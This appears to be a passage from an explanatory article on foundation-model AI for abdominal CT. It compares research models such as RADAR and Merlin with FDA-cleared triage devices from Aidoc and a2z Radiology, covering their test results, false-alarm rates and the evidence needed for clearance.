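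The radiologists were at a disadvantage because in a hospital they would usually also know the patient's symptoms, medical history and blood results. A set of 300 patients is also small for 146 findings. If a finding appears in 3% of patients, only nine have it, so the study can support a claim about average performance but not about each finding.

A second part of the study tested how well doctors perform with the model's help, which AUROC does not measure. With RADAR's prompts, the radiologists' sensitivity rose by about 10% and their reading time fell by an average of 30.7% per case. In some tests, junior radiologists with AI help had higher sensitivity than senior ones.

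If a scan takes 20 minutes to read, a 30.7% cut saves about six minutes. The gain in sensitivity is harder to interpret, because a 10% increase could take a radiologist from detecting 60% of cases to 66%, or to 70% if it means percentage points. 季 also gives no figure for false alarms, which could rise along with sensitivity if doctors accept too many of the model's suggestions.

RADAR's developers don't present it as a replacement for specialised tools. DAMO says that single-disease models are valuable mainly for their precision and general models for their coverage, and that each suits different clinical situations. It compares RADAR to navigation software that points out what a doctor might overlook. This division of labour makes sense, because a general model could check every abdominal scan for unexpected findings while a dedicated detector could examine the pancreas of a high-risk patient.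 DAMO has developed both kinds of model, so the division also suits its own interests.

Blankemeier and colleagues didn't test Merlin with or against radiologists, but Astra, a report-writing model built on Merlin's encoder, has been tested with them. According to its download page, *weight for Astra*, junior and mid-level radiologists drafted chest reports 29.6% faster with Astra's help, and their abdominal reports were 11.3% more complete. The hospitals used Astra without tuning it on their own data. Astra's language model and much larger training set also contribute to these results, so they are weak evidence of how Merlin would perform on its own.

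### How a tool with many findings gets cleared

In the United States, a company has to state an intended use for its device, so it can't get clearance for a general ability to read scans. The FDA judges the device against that use and, under 510(k), compares it with a device already on the market.

The clearest example for abdominal CT is a device from the company Aidoc, which the FDA (2026) cleared on 7 January 2026. It checks scans for 11 urgent findings and alerts the hospital when it detects a possible one. The comparison device was an earlier Aidoc product that checks only for aortic dissection. Aidoc argued that both have the same purpose of bringing urgent scans to a doctor's attention sooner.

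Aidoc had to show that the device works for each of the 11 findings separately. It tested each one on 280 scans, about half of them positive, from six US sites. Three senior radiologists judged whether each scan showed the finding. The target for each finding was an AUROC above 0.95, with sensitivity and specificity of at least 80%. Aidoc also tested four alternative thresholds, the strictest of which gives the fewest false alarms.

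| Finding | AUROC | Sensitivity / specificity, default | Sensitivity / specificity, strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverticulitis | 0.999 | 98.6% / 98.5% | 96.6% / 100% |
| Abscess | 0.992 | 95.0% / 95.7% | 94.2% / 98.6% |
| Appendicitis | 0.995 | 97.9% / 97.8% | 96.5% / 100% |
| Poor blood supply to the bowel, or gas in its wall | 0.988 | 96.6% / 96.3% | 89.7% / 99.3% |
| Obstructing kidney stone | 0.986 | 94.0% / 96.9% | 88.0% / 100% |
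| Small bowel obstruction | 0.974 | 95.5% / 96.0% | 87.7% / 100% |
| Large bowel obstruction | 0.996 | 97.9% / 99.3% | 91.7% / 99.3% |
| Spleen injury | 1.000 | 99.3% / 98.6% | 90.7% / 100% |
| Liver injury | 0.999 | 98.6% / 98.6% | 90.7% / 100% |
| Kidney injury | 0.998 | 98.6% / 99.3% | 95.7% / 100% |
| Pelvic fracture | 0.989 | 96.5% / 96.4% | 91.6% / 99.3% |

These scores are much higher than those of the research models. For bowel obstruction, for example, Merlin scored 0.902 and Pillar-0 scored 0.950 with a trained probe at UCSF. But Aidoc selected its test cases and had three experts label them, whereas the UCSF test took its labels from routine reports and included the natural mix of patients, with borderline cases. The scores therefore don't show how far apart the models would be on the same scans.

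Even at this level of accuracy, false alarms add up across findings. If the errors were independent, about 24% of scans with none of the 11 findings would set off at least one alarm at the default thresholds. At the strictest thresholds, the figure would be about 3.5%, but the device would miss roughly one in eight small bowel obstructions. Eleven separate tools with the same error rates would produce just as many false alarms, because the problem comes from the number of findings being checked.

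False alarms add up as a model checks for more findings, as they do with Merlin's phenotypes. Under the same bell-curve assumption, RADAR's AUROC of 0.913 would allow a sensitivity and specificity of about 83% each, which would mean around 24 false alarms per scan across 146 findings. The developers can set stricter thresholds, but a broad model has to be extremely accurate on each finding for its alarms to be useful without a doctor filtering them.

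The clearance also doesn't allow Aidoc's device to diagnose, declare a scan normal, or move it down the queue. The device sends a low-quality preview image marked as unsuitable for diagnosis, and a doctor must still examine the full scan. Alerts arrived after 45 seconds on average, but the test used past scans, so it doesn't show whether patients were treated sooner or did better.

### Which cleared products use a foundation model

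According to the FDA's published summary, the modules in Aidoc's device are fine-tuned from a "locked" foundation model, whose weights no longer change. Aidoc trained the algorithm on images that people had labelled for each finding. The device is therefore closer to a set of specialised tools with a common base than to a model that answers any question from a text prompt.

Aidoc (2026) markets the 11 findings together with three that the FDA had already cleared, including aortic dissection. Another FDA letter (2026) describes a second device, which covers a collapsed lung, fluid around the heart, a large aortic aneurysm, and a fractured or dislocated shoulder. Of these, only the aneurysm is commonly found in the abdomen.

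Another company, a2z Radiology AI, received clearance in November 2025 for a device that flags seven urgent findings on abdominal and pelvic scans. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Clearance to a2z Radiology AI for Unified-Triage* (2025) describes it as the first single system of this kind on the US market. The company also had to aim for an AUROC above 0.95, and the device scored 0.985 for acute gallbladder inflammation, according to Innolitics' *K252366 · A2z Radiology Ai, Inc. · QAS · Nov 24, 2025 · Radiology*, a summary of the FDA record. The test set had 675 scans from 643 patients.

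It is less clear whether a2z's device uses a foundation model. Its FDA summary mentions only "deep learning algorithms", while the founders speak publicly of a generalist system. In *Analysis of K252366 a2z-Unified-Triage*, Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, interprets the device as probably a general model inside a restricted product. The model might detect much more, but the company makes only seven claims, which it can support with evidence. The FDA record also includes an agreed plan for future changes, which lets the company make specified updates without applying again. This partly solves the problem of maintaining a shared model.

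Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026) counted 14 cleared devices of all kinds that use foundation models or similar technology, as of 1 May 2026. The evidence that many of them do is weak. The term "foundation model" appears only in the summaries of Aidoc's two multi-finding devices. For eight others, Innolitics inferred the technology from press releases, research papers or the breadth of the product. Innolitics explains that one of these, Paige Prostate, is older than Paige's foundation model and uses a different design. According to Aidoc's January summary, its earlier aortic dissection device also came from a foundation model, although Innolitics says that device's own summary doesn't mention it.

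### What Merlin would have to show

Merlin isn't among the 14 devices on Innolitics' list, and it appears to still be a research model. NIH reports that Merlin's developers hope to use precedents to win approval for simpler tasks soon, and to improve the model at harder ones such as report writing.

A test like Aidoc's would be demanding for Merlin. For each finding, 48% to 65% of Aidoc's test scans had slices 2.5 to 5 mm thick, about a fifth came from Canon scanners, and the device's intended use includes scans without contrast dye. Merlin's training set has almost no slices thicker than 3 mm, no Canon scans and hardly any scans without dye. Merlin's developers would need to train it on more varied scans or limit their claim to the kinds of scans in its training set. They would also need expert labels for testing, because most of Merlin's current scores are based on routine reports and diagnosis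 codes.

They also couldn't seek clearance for all 752 tasks at once. With 280 scans for each of the 692 phenotypes, three radiologists would each have to make almost 194,000 judgements. For many phenotypes, such as high blood pressure, the radiologists couldn't determine the right answer from the scan alone.

Choosing a first task is also difficult. Alerts are for urgent conditions, but Merlin's more reliable findings include an enlarged spleen and a missing gallbladder, which can usually wait. Merlin is weaker on free air and appendicitis, where an early alert could matter most. Aortic aneurysm may be the best candidate, because it can be urgent and Merlin still detected it well at a hospital in another state. Outlining organs would be a simpler task, but TotalSegmentator already does this and is free.
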